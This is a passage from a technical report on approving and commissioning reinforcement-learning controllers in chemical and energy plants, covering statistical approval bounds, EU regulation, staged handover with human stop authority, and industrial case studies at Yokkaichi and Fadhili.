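The network can be wrong, so the procedure measures its errors on about 500 further policies. It tests each policy in fresh random runs under the contract, and the developers consider 500 runs per policy enough. If more than 5% of a policy's runs fail, the policy is unsafe and the network's error is 1 minus its rating. For a safe policy, the error is zero. The software sorts the 500 errors and adds the 451st smallest to the rating of every new policy as a correction. Statisticians call such a margin, derived from past prediction errors, a conformal bound.

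**Deciding.** There are three possible outcomes:

- **Deploy** if the rating plus the correction is at most 0.05.
- **Reject** if the rating alone is above 0.05.
- **Abstain** in all other cases, and leave the plant to the fallback controller.

With a correction of 0.02, a policy rated 0.01 goes live, one rated 0.04 leads to an abstention and one rated 0.20 fails. If the new policy comes from the same source as the 500, the chance that its error exceeds the correction is at most 10%. An unsafe policy is approved only if its rating is 0.05 or less, which means its error is at least 0.95. That error is larger than any correction that permits approval, so the chance that the new policy is both unsafe and approved is also at most 10%.

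### How well it worked

The first four rows of the table show controllers that went live without a separate approval procedure. The figures are averages over both simulators.

| Controller or approval method | Approved controllers that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| Standard RL (PPO) | 29.4% |
| PPO with a self-adjusting multiplier | 14.2% |
| CPO | 12.8% |
| Robust MPC | 11.2% |
| Best other approval method in the main comparison | 8.6% |
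| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% |

*DEPLOY-RL* reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies, against 79.8% for the method with 8.6% wrong approvals. A closer competitor, a search that ignored the contract, appears only in a second comparison, in which the developers adjusted every method to decide on 85% of policies. There *DEPLOY-RL* wrongly approved 4.8% and the search 7.2%. *DEPLOY-RL* also needed modestly fewer test runs, 152 against 185. The option to abstain mattered most, since removing it raised wrong approvals to 16.4%.

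In the table, both constrained algorithms more than halved the share of unsafe policies compared with standard PPO, so they should lead to fewer rejections and less retraining, although the study did not measure commissioning time. Robust MPC, the type of controller that serves as the fallback, was unsafe in 11.2% of cases, so the fallback needs its own tests under the contract.

### Limits of the guarantee

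The guarantee is that the chance of a policy being both unsafe and approved is at most 10%. The share of approved policies that are unsafe can be higher. If the procedure approved only half of all comparable policies, up to a fifth of the approved ones could be unsafe and the guarantee would still hold. The measured 4.4% is lower, but it is an experimental result that the theory does not guarantee in other settings.

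The guarantee also holds only on average across policies from one source. The developers trained their policies with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random starts. A plant's engineers are more likely to train a few policies and submit the best, which violates the assumption that the new policy resembles the others.

Wrong approvals also rose when actual conditions differed from the contract, to 7.2% at a 10% difference and 19.4% at a 30% difference. Recalibrating with recent data reduced the error rate at 30% to 9.2%. These results all come from simulation, and the developers recommend checking the simulator and running the policy alongside the existing controller before it takes over.

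For a single policy, a simpler test may be enough. If engineers draw 152 random runs from the same contract and no more than two fail, they can be 95% confident that the policy fails in fewer than 5% of runs. This test needs no neural network or other policies. By comparison, 500 calibration policies with 500 runs each require 250,000 simulated runs, which would take almost six months on one processor at one minute per run. The published comparisons do not appear to include this direct test. *DEPLOY-RL*'s method makes more sense for certifying many similar policies or finding out where a policy fails.

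### Standards and legal duties

The duties depend mainly on whether the learned controller is part of a safety function. A neural network that decides when to cut a furnace's fuel is part of one, but an agent that chooses the furnace's setpoints is not, provided separate conventional devices protect the furnace.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main technical document on this distinction. In Europe, manufacturers have to follow the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), and the AI Act, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July 2026. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is written for owners of critical infrastructure.

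| Document | Status in December 2026 | Controller outside the safety function | Controller inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Non-binding, January 2024 | Covers the use of conventional safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment | Covers the risks of AI in the function and methods for dealing with them |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment, including foreseeable changes in behaviour | Third-party assessment if the behaviour is "self-evolving" |
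| AI Act, as amended | High-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Exempt if it only optimises or automates, unless its failure would endanger health or safety | Safety component, and high-risk if further conditions apply |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC | Voluntary, 3 December 2025 | Points for human intervention, a fallback, logs and staged tests | Language models "almost certainly" unsuitable for safety decisions |

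TR 5469 is a technical report, a type of document that offers guidance but imposes no requirements, according to the testing and certification company Nemko. Its successor, TS 22440, will have requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, engineers are to use Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards, such as IEC 61508. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the new requirements appear, a company that puts a learned policy inside a safety function has little specific guidance on what evidence will be enough.

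### The dispute over "self-evolving" behaviour

The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation covers assemblies of linked parts with a drive system and at least one moving part, such as a robot or a packaging line. A pressure vessel with no moving parts does not fit this definition.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of products that need an outside assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and another is machines with such systems built in. A policy that keeps learning while it performs a safety function is clearly covered. Most trained policies no longer change in operation, and it is less clear whether they are covered, because the regulation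 does not define "self-evolving".

Intertek (2025) argues that the term includes these frozen policies, because training produced their behaviour and they can respond unpredictably to new situations. It names reinforcement learning as an example. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in a broad reading. The regulation's text on risk assessment, which IBF Solutions quotes, supports a narrower reading. It refers to hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen policy does not evolve in this way.

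The European Commission's official guide might settle the question, although it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved the chapter on cybersecurity and control systems on 5 November 2026, but the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. Manufacturers therefore have to choose an interpretation weeks before the regulation applies.

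Most RL controllers avoid the problem because they are outside the safety function, but it can still arise in the safety cage. A fixed range limit involves no learning, but some safety filters use a neural network to predict which actions are safe. If the risk assessment relies on such a filter to protect people, the filter may count as a learned safety function even though the controller does not. This is a practical reason to use conventional methods in any part of the cage that protects people.

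### When an optimiser counts as a safety component

Under the amended AI Act, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that only optimises performance or automates a process does not qualify unless its failure "would endanger health and safety".

An agent that saves fuel in a fired heater could be classified either way. If it shuts off the flow through the tubes, they may burst, but the interlock should cut the fuel first. The new paragraphs don't specify whether to assume the interlock works when judging the agent's failure. A careful owner would use the hazard analysis to show that no single failure of the agent can hurt anyone, and keep that analysis in the approval file.

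Under the EU AI Act, a safety component is a high-risk system only in two cases. The first is when it belongs to a regulated product that requires third-party assessment, and the rules for this case apply from 2 August 2028. The second is when its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027. The European Union postponed both sets of rules because standards and national authorities were not ready.

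The amendment removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must write corresponding ones into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, expects that manufacturers will therefore not need a second assessment under the AI Act. The amendment also allows trials of high-risk AI under real conditions before it goes on the market, though for machinery this depends on each member state.

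### New routes into the control network

An agent needs to receive measurements from the plant and send commands back. If it runs on a cloud server, both pass through networks that the control system may not have been connected to before. An attacker who takes over the server could then change setpoints without breaking into the control system itself.

CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer that the plant push data out and that the AI system have no permanent access to the control network. This suits training and monitoring, but an agent that controls equipment has to send commands back. One solution is to train the agent outside the control network and run the finished policy on a computer inside it. New versions then enter through the same checked route as other control software, and the plant keeps running if the internet connection fails. The agencies also advise owners to ask suppliers whether their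 product works without a continuous connection, and to keep the ability to switch off AI features.

An attacker can cause harm without changing the policy. Koelemij points out that an autonomous system acts on a digital picture of the process, and that false data can lead it to decisions that are logical but unsafe. If an attacker shifts the reactor's temperature signal down by 3 °C, the control loop holds the reading at 88 °C while the reactor is at 91 °C. The agent and the safety filter both receive the false reading, so neither reacts. An interlock with its own sensor measures the real temperature.

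The price data, the reward settings and the limits stored in the safety cage also need protection against corruption. A false product price could lead a retrained agent to run the reactor hotter without any single command looking suspicious. The Machinery Regulation now requires protection against this kind of corruption. According to BSI's description, the TS 22440 series will give general advice on how security threats affect the safety of AI systems.

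### Retesting after retraining

A retrained policy is a new policy, even if the code, the reward and the settings are the same. Yoo and colleagues trained agents with the same flat penalty, and some obeyed the limits while others broke them, depending only on the random start. Engineers therefore restart the count of clean runs from zero each time they retrain.

Frequent retraining is hard to approve if every new version must be tested on real control hardware. A simulator that takes one minute per simulated day can run 300 test days in five hours, so engineers can easily repeat the test every month. The same test takes 300 days on hardware that runs in real time. Approval of later versions will therefore depend mostly on the simulator, which engineers must recalibrate as the plant ages. They should also repeat the stress tests that earlier versions failed, add new random tests, and keep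 the previous policy ready to restore.

A policy that keeps learning in operation is harder to approve, because it may change before anyone finishes testing it. Test results for one version are weak evidence about the next, so the case for safety has to rest on the interlocks and the cage of fixed limits around the policy. If engineers have tested a fixed range limit thoroughly and do not change it, those results remain valid after retraining, but retraining invalidates earlier evidence about product quality, energy use or limits outside the cage.

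Other changes require new tests too. A replacement valve may respond more slowly, a new feedstock may release more heat, and a wider operating range includes conditions the old tests did not cover. Koelemij recommends formal change management for models and data sources, since a model that once passed may no longer suit the plant.

Retraining can have legal consequences too. Under the Machinery Regulation, an unplanned digital change is a "substantial modification" if it creates or increases a risk and therefore requires, for example, a new protective device that alters the existing safety control system. A manufacturer that expects to retrain can cover the planned changes in the original risk assessment. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems in use before the new dates, but only until their design changes significantly. Before scheduling any retraining, owners who plan to rely on that exemption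 should find out whether the authorities regard it as a significant design change.

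## Handing over control in stages

A policy can pass its approval tests without having moved a valve in the real plant. Engineers therefore hand over control in stages, giving the agent more authority only after it has behaved well with less. Each stage needs an entry test, an exit test and a clear rule about who can stop the agent.

Suppose the reactor from the earlier sections runs at a setpoint of 84 °C under its existing controls, and the agent's best setpoint in simulation is 88 °C. A handover plan might look like this:

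| Stage | Entry test | Exit test | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the agent calculates setpoints, but nothing carries them out | Policy has passed its simulator tests | Two weeks without missing data, impossible proposals or unexplained differences from the existing controller | The engineer in charge; the plant is unaffected |
| Advisory stage: operators enter the setpoints they accept | Operators have practised on the simulator | Temperatures respond as predicted; engineers have explained every type of rejected advice | Any operator, by ignoring the advice |
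| Closed loop within narrow limits: 83 to 85 °C, day shifts only | Fallback and switching tested on the plant | 30 days without a violation; engineers have explained every stop | Any operator, without asking; the safety cage, automatically |
| Wider limits: up to 88 °C, then nights and weekends | Plant data match the simulator at the present range | 30 days without a violation at each new range | As above |
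| Routine use | Owner has compared costs and safety with the old controller | None; the agent goes back a stage if violations or interventions exceed the agreed rate | As above; the plant manager can also withdraw approval |

The interlocks stay active at every stage and can trip the plant. The thresholds in the table are examples, and a hazardous process would need longer periods.

### What each stage can reveal

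Shadow running mainly tests the connection to the plant. It exposes swapped sensors, wrong units and measurements that exist only in the simulator. It cannot show what the agent's actions would do, because the old controller still runs the plant. If the agent proposes 88 °C all week while the reactor stays at 84 °C, the engineers still do not know whether the cooling can hold 88 °C. If a policy takes its own previous action as an input, it needs the old controller's executed action instead during shadow running, because its own proposals were never carried out.

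In the advisory stage, the plant responds only to the agent's choices that operators accept. An agent that acts every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day. If operators reject 5% of them, nearly five actions a day that they would have stopped will reach the plant once the loop closes. Engineers should therefore try the rejected actions on the simulator. They should also record how long operators take to enter each accepted action, because a closed loop acts without that delay.

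The advisory stage suits slow processes. The Darmstadt heating network required 480 decisions a day, too many for anyone to enter by hand. For an agent that fast, engineers need longer shadow running and tighter initial limits instead of an advisory stage.

Narrow limits protect the plant but also hide much of what the agent would do with a wider range. If the agent would choose 88 °C but its maximum is 85 °C, it will stay at 85 °C nearly all the time, so the stage tests the switching and the fallback more than the agent's decisions. Engineers learn more from planned moves between 83 and 85 °C, because they can compare each response with the simulator's prediction. Trouble-free days at 85 °C are weak evidence about 88 °C, so the count of those days should start again whenever the range widens.

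It also helps to expand one thing at a time: the range, the step size, the operating hours or the number of units. If engineers extend the range and start running at night in the same week, they will struggle to find the cause of a new oscillation. Zhan and colleagues did this in their data centre by adding cooling units a few at a time.

### Switching without a jump

Every stage from the first closed-loop stage onwards depends on being able to switch controllers at any moment. Bumpless transfer is a switch that causes no jump in the controller output. Without it, stopping the agent can upset the plant, so operators will hesitate to stop it.

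The usual cause of a jump is the integral term of the PID loop, which adds up past errors. Suppose an agent takes over a heating valve that is 62% open and holds the reactor at 84 °C without moving the valve. The PID loop keeps calculating in the background with a setpoint of 85 °C. If its integral gain is 0.5 percentage points per degree-minute, the integral term grows by 30 points in an hour. With a proportional gain of 2 points per degree, the loop's output is then 62 + 30 + 2 = 94%. If an operator switched back at that point, the valve would jump from 62% to 94% open.

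The remedy is to make the idle loop track the real valve. At every step, the software sets

integral term = actual output − proportional term − derivative term

In the example, this is 62 − 2 − 0 = 60%, so the PID loop's output at the switch is 60 + 2 = 62%. The valve does not move at first, and the loop then corrects the one-degree error gradually.

Most policies have no integral term to reset, so a switch to the agent needs a different method. The software can start from the present output and limit the rate of change. If the valve is at 62%, the agent calls for 70% and the limit is one percentage point a minute, the valve takes eight minutes to get there. For a supervisory agent, the software does the same with the setpoint. A policy with memory also needs a recent history of measurements and executed actions before it takes over, or its first outputs will depend on an empty record.

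A bumpless transfer is wrong in an emergency. If the safety cage removes the agent for opening the heating valve too far, a bumpless transfer would at first keep the valve where the agent left it. Engineers therefore need a separate protective transfer that immediately moves the valve to a safe position. They should test both transfers on the plant before the agent first runs in closed loop.

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

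The longest-running published case comes from a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The control system supplier Yokogawa provided the agent. Nearly all the evidence comes from these companies. This includes Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored report on a talk at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference.

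The column separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Its heat comes from steam and from waste heat, whose supply varies. Rain or a sudden temperature change can disturb the column. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible.

Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said the team did not want to replace PID or advanced process control where they already worked. The team looked for a task that still needed frequent manual action, had a clear objective and useful data, and mattered for stability, quality and energy use. Plant staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional methods.

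The project began in August 2020. Its agent uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an RL algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The team built a simulator from the column's design information, and the agent learned its policy there in about 30 trials, according to Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*.

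Yokogawa (2022) lists the checks that followed. The engineers used past operating data to check whether control was stable and what the agent did when problems occurred. They used live data to check whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the agent's instructions. If the agent's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training it.

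For six months, operators reviewed the agent's recommendations and typed the accepted valve settings into the DCS by hand. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, they would have had about 17,000 chances to spot a mistake. The team then closed the loop, placing rule-based limits on the agent and keeping the existing alarms and interlocks active. Operators could stop the agent and return to conventional operation.

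The agent had direct control of the valves, which industry guidance rarely allows in safety-critical plants. But here the agent took over from a person who acted every 15 minutes, not from a fast control loop.

To count as a success, the trial had to last at least 30 days and finish before a scheduled maintenance shutdown. The agent ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. ENEOS reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product in those 840 hours. Even if each day counts as an independent run, 35 days without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 8% per day, so the longer record is more informative.

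The test resumed after the shutdown and continued for about a year, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C and the feedstock changed daily. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that the plant had formally adopted the agent. By 2026 the agent had been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to Sakura.

ENEOS and Yokogawa report that the agent cut steam consumption by about 40% relative to manual operation, not MPC. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, this figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the plant's total steam use fell by a smaller percentage. Some of the saving probably came from adjusting two valves together continuously, which any working automatic controller would have done. Conventional automation had failed on this column, so the companies had no such controller for comparison.

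### Several agents at Fadhili

Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm at a much larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* describes the project, which the companies announced in 2025. Several coordinated agents control a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. An amine solution absorbs the gases, and steam then heats the solution so the plant can reuse it.

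Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, assessed them and connected them to the plant's existing control system and safety functions. It introduced the agents in three phases, each covering more of the unit. In the first results, the unit used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. The companies announced these early figures while a detailed evaluation was still under way. They did not state the baseline or the length of the comparison in the announcement, so the savings cannot be compared with those at Yokkaichi.

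When agents take over a plant one section at a time, each new agent changes the flows and temperatures that reach the others, so their earlier test results no longer fully apply. Operators may also need to stop one agent and leave the rest running. The handover plan should therefore include tests with each agent switched off in turn.

### From a project to a standard function

RL control is now part of a mainstream industrial control system. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of CENTUM, its DCS, with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, identifies the control function as FKDPP. This is consistent with Gas Processing News' *Yokogawa releases next generation of CENTUM VP integrated production control system*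 (2025), which covers an earlier release and names FKDPP as Yokogawa's control AI.

According to Le Fil IA, the agent runs as a block inside the controller that executes the plant's ordinary loops, and operators watch it on their usual screens as they would a PID loop. At Yokkaichi, the agent exchanged data with the DCS through a separate interface. A built-in block removes that interface and some of the engineering work around it. However, a fault in the shared controller could stop the agent and its fallback loops together, which is one more reason for the interlocks to have their own hardware.

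The product does not come with a policy for a particular plant, so the agent still has to learn on a simulator of the process, and the owner still has to evaluate it before it goes live. The stages of handover remain, although the software may make moving between them easier.

In the same month, another chemical company, Evonik, publicised COMPAS, an AI system that its subsidiary Evonik Oxeno uses at plants in Marl and Antwerp. Evonik says engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained AI models to reproduce the results within seconds. The models therefore learned from simulated examples rather than by reinforcement learning. COMPAS shows operators efficient settings on a dashboard and leaves the final decision to them, so it does not close the control loop either.

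COMPAS is still relevant to the advisory stage. In its first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%. If operators can enter settings often enough, a plant owner may get much of the benefit from advice alone. The owner could reasonably stop there if closing the loop would not save enough more to justify the added risk and testing.

### Operator acceptance and unfamiliar behaviour

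In practice, operators decide how long an agent stays on. Sakura credits the six months of advisory running with helping the operators at Yokkaichi understand and trust the model. Even so, during the 35-day trial, operators phoned one member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the agent. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

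Although the trial went well, the calls suggest a minor problem with the handover. An operator who has to ask permission does not really have the power to stop the agent, and may lose critical minutes by asking. A target of 30 uninterrupted days makes this worse, because anyone who stops the agent as a precaution appears to spoil the trial. It is better to count each stop, ask for the reason and treat precautionary stops as useful information.

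Strange behaviour by the agent may be a better strategy or a fault. Staff at Yokkaichi say that some coordinated moves were bound to look odd, because a person cannot work two valves at once, and that they have learned from watching them. An operator who sees only the valve positions cannot tell a better strategy from a fault. The screen should also show what the agent's model predicts, such as a 1% rise in level within 20 minutes. If the level rises by 4% instead, the operator has a clear reason to intervene.

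In *スマート保安事例集*, an industrial safety casebook from Japan's economy ministry (METI), Yokogawa and JSR advise project leaders to admit that new technology can add to operators' work at first, explain its benefits, and answer concerns about product quality one by one. The two companies held workshops for everyone affected, which gave operators a say before the agent appeared on their screens.

Later on, staff may trust the agent too much. The same staff who described the nervous phone calls now put the agent's reliability at "100%". People who have seen no failures for years may watch less closely, so a slow drift in the column could go unnoticed until an alarm sounds.

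### Keeping the manual skill

At Yokkaichi, operators are part of the fallback. Conventional loops could not manage the two valves on their own, so when someone stops the agent, a person has to go back to adjusting them every 15 minutes. The fallback was strong in 2022, when operators did this every day, but after four years of automatic operation, some operators may hardly have done it.

The companies do not report whether skills have declined. Kansai Electric, a Japanese power company that automated inspection rounds at a power station without using RL, raises this concern in METI's casebook. It still depends on veterans to respond to incidents, and it fears that technical ability will fade as routine work disappears. Its new manuals include added notes that explain the key points of each task as well as the steps.

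Operators need practice as well as written notes. The owner could have each shift run the column by hand for a few hours every month and record how well the operators hold the level. This uses some extra steam, but it tests the manual fallback under real conditions and gives the owner an up-to-date manual baseline. Operators can rehearse rare disturbances on the simulator used to train the agent. If a shift can no longer control the column by hand, the agent should run only with a more experienced operator present.

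### When equipment or feedstock changes

A change in the plant can send the agent back to an earlier stage. How far back it goes depends on how much of the old evidence still applies.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Identical replacement valve or sensor | Check calibration and response, then run a few days within narrow limits |
| Faster, slower or larger valve | Update the simulator, repeat the tests, then restart within narrow limits |
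| Feedstock outside the tested range | Switch to the fallback before it arrives; test in simulation, then resume with an advisory stage |
| Planned shutdown | Use the fallback during shutdown and start-up; resume with shadow running once the plant is steady |
| New policy version | Run it in shadow beside the current one, then repeat the later stages |

Feedstock needs particular care because laboratory results may arrive hours after the material does. If the tank supplying the reactor changes at noon and the analysis is ready at four, the agent could spend four hours acting on the wrong composition. The tank schedule is therefore a better trigger for the switch than the laboratory result.

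The Yokkaichi record on such changes is ambiguous. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa cited as evidence of robustness that the same model could remain in use after modifications during the 2022 shutdown. But its later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after that shutdown. Both statements can be true if the old model would have worked and the team improved it anyway. In that case, most of the following year's operation tested the new version and is little evidence of how well an unchanged policy copes with a modified plant.

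At the time of the interview, the staff were also building another model. The current one kept the liquid level within 5% of its target, and they wanted the new one to keep it within 2%. They planned to return to the current model if the new one failed, which is a good precaution as long as the plant stays the same. If a valve or the feedstock has changed in the meantime, the older model's test results may no longer apply, and it is safer to return to conventional control.

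### What success stories leave out

Yokkaichi shows that an RL agent can control a real distillation column for years, and Fadhili suggests that the approach can extend to a larger unit. Neither case shows how often such projects succeed. If Yokogawa had started 20 projects and abandoned 18 in simulation or at the advisory stage, the two public cases would look the same as if it had started two and completed both.

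In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan said the company had met few integration problems in its trials and projects. He described three successes: the butadiene column, Fadhili and a trial at a Japanese brewery that cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240. He did not say how many trials there had been or how many customers had decided against continuing. Suppliers and owners have little reason to advertise a failed trial, whereas the Darmstadt researchers published results for an agent that did worse than the old rules.

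ENEOS also made success more likely by choosing a column that had good data and a slow decision cycle and was laborious to control by hand. This was sensible engineering, but it makes the results a poor guide to how an agent would perform on a well-tuned loop elsewhere. A buyer should ask the supplier how many projects reached each stage of handover, why the others stopped, and how often operators or software removed the agent after it went live.

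The published cases contain even less evidence about the value of better constraint handling. The agent at Yokkaichi had rule-based limits, and Gopalakrishnan describes a reward that penalises FKDPP for moving towards its boundaries. Neither company reports a comparison with a differently constrained agent, so nobody outside the project can tell whether these measures shortened the six-month advisory period or only made it safer.

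## What commissioning costs and how constraint handling changes it

A plant owner pays for seven things before an RL controller goes into routine use. Better constraint handling could make some of them cheaper, but it also adds work.

| Cost | What the owner pays for | Possible effect of better constraint handling |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Engineers' time to build and calibrate a simulator | More work if a safety filter needs its own model of each limit |
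| Tuning runs | Computer time, and engineers' time to judge each result | Fewer penalty weights to find, but new settings |
| Plant time | Equipment, energy and staff during trials | Fewer trials, or more cautious ones |
| Off-specification product | Discounts, rework and waste | Fewer violations while the agent learns |
| Trips | Lost production, restarts and wear | Fewer demands on the interlocks |
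| Supervised running | Operators' and engineers' time, and delayed savings | A shorter stage, if staff trust the limits sooner |
| Approval | Tests, documents and reviewers' time | Fewer failed tests, but the filter needs evidence too |

No published study appears to compare the hours or money needed to commission the same controller with hand-tuned penalties and with another way of handling limits. Companies may have such figures in their project accounts. The published evidence is indirect because researchers have instead counted training runs, experiments or simulated years, usually for one cost item at a time.

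### What a tuning run costs

Searching for a penalty weight takes little time if the simulator is fast. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to run a heat pump in a simulated house in Brussels, and each training run took 10 to 13 minutes on a graphics processor. A search of seven runs at that speed takes less than two hours, compared with about 12 days at the 40 hours per run that the tokamak team started with.

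The heat pump study also comes closest to a count of tuning runs under both approaches. The agents had to minimize electricity use while keeping the temperature within a comfort band. Some had a fixed penalty weight, for which the researchers tried 12 values from 0.02 to 2, and others had a Lagrange multiplier. Because the best learning rate and other settings can change with the weight, the researchers ran a separate search of 128 trials for each weight, or 1,536 trials for each underlying algorithm. With a multiplier, each algorithm needed only one search of 128 trials.

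The twelvefold difference is not a measured saving, because the researchers wanted to map the whole trade-off between energy and comfort, and an engineer looking for one acceptable controller might stop after three or four weights. The multiplier also never settled. In all ten runs it rose to its cap of 100, which the researchers had picked by hand, because no policy could meet a budget of zero when some episodes began outside the comfort band.

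The table shows average results for two-week tests in the heating season. SAC is a standard learning algorithm, and a PI controller is a PID controller without the derivative term.

| Controller | Electricity (kWh per m²) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| PI controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| SAC, penalty weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, penalty weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| SAC, multiplier capped at 100 | 2.81 | 7.5 |
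| MPC, penalty weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, strict limits | 2.30 | 4.3 |

The agent with the multiplier used 33% more electricity than the one with a weight of 2, and 12% more than the PI controller. It kept the house more comfortable than either, but an owner who chose it to save on tuning might have higher electricity bills every winter. Fewer tuning runs are therefore a saving only if the finished controllers are equally good. Liebeskind and colleagues note that a budget above zero would let the multiplier settle, although this changes the specification.

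The potential saving grows with the number of weights. According to *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, rewards for walking robots can have as many as 16 terms with 11 different hand-picked values, and adjusting one setting may take four more training runs. At that rate, adjusting each of the 11 values once would take 44 runs. The potential saving is much smaller for a plant controller with one or two limits.

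Engineers can also shorten the search for weights without constrained RL. Lademann and colleagues expressed energy and maintenance costs in money in the reward for the Darmstadt heating network, so they had to choose weights only for the other terms, such as temperature deviations.

### Replacing the whole reward with constraints

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) tried to eliminate reward weights by setting the reward to zero and describing the entire task as constraints, each with its own self-adjusting multiplier.

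A Sony robot with six telescopic legs had to stand up from a random position. By the end, every hip joint had to be within 0.001 radians of its target and every knee within a millimetre. These requirements made up 12 constraints, and others prohibited falling, touching the floor with the body, swinging a leg too fast and finishing at a tilt.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents with five hand-designed rewards. Each reward measured closeness to the upright pose differently and subtracted a point for a fall. None of these agents reached the upright pose, but an agent trained with only the pose and fall constraints did. A policy trained with all the constraints then raised the real robot from all 19 starting positions the team tried.

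The cost here is tuning runs, although the researchers counted failed designs and did not report how long they spent on the five rewards. They accept that another reward might have succeeded. Some trial and error remained with constraints. Two other algorithms failed to learn the task, and the successful one still needed a learning rate for its multipliers and an interval between their updates.

The method suits a robot with a clear final position better than a plant that has to maximise a quantity such as earnings. The reactor in the earlier examples could earn 84 euros an hour within its temperature budget. If the owner set the goal as a constraint of at least 80 euros an hour, an agent that earned 80 would have no incentive to earn more. For such plants, Ishihara and colleagues suggest combining constraints with a reward, which is ordinary constrained RL.

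### Experiment time on a vehicle's cooling system

Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) measured plant time in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*. They work at the truck maker DAF, the research organisation TNO and Eindhoven University of Technology. Their agent tuned the heat pump that cools an electric vehicle's cabin by choosing one setpoint, the subcooling, which is how far the refrigerant cools below its condensing temperature. The aim was to run the pump efficiently and still cool the cabin, while keeping the pressure after the compressor below 21 bar.

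The search works like this:

1. The agent starts at a setpoint known to be safe, 15 °C, and tries half a degree either side to find out which direction brings the pressure closer to its limit.
2. A statistical model estimates the reward for every setpoint and how uncertain each estimate is.
3. The agent next tests the most uncertain setpoint among those that could still turn out to be the best.
4. If that setpoint lies closer to the limit than any tried so far, the agent moves only part of the way. The step is 30 divided by a danger score that rises steeply near the limit. The search stops if the score reaches 170, when a step would be less than 0.2 °C.

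Each experiment takes about five minutes because the system has to settle before the measurement is valid. In simulation, the researchers compared this search with two methods that ignored the limit.

| Method | Experiments | Time | Pressure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe search | 18 | 1.5 hours | Kept |
| Most uncertain setpoint first | 22 | 1.83 hours | Broken |
| Random | 25 | 2.08 hours | Broken |

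All three methods ended within about half a degree of the best setpoint. The safe search took 20 minutes (18%) less than the uncertainty method and 35 minutes (28%) less than the random one. Some of this saving probably came from avoiding useless tests, because the other two methods could choose any setpoint from 3 to 40 °C, even though those above 25 °C were unsafe. Neither of them used a penalty, so the comparison cannot show whether a constraint is quicker than a penalty.

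The team also ran the safe search on a real vehicle on a test bench, with pressure limits of 21 and 19 bar. It kept within both limits and came within 2% of the best possible reward. The team did not test the other methods on the bench, so the time savings were measured only in simulation.

The safe search has 18 settings and the comparison methods have 11. Garg and colleagues chose some of the extra ones by trial and error and do not report how long this took. An hour of an engineer's time would cancel the 35 minutes saved on one search. But if the same settings worked for 200 combinations of temperature and humidity, and each search saved 35 minutes, the total saving would be about 117 hours on the test bench.

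### Starting safely in an energy system

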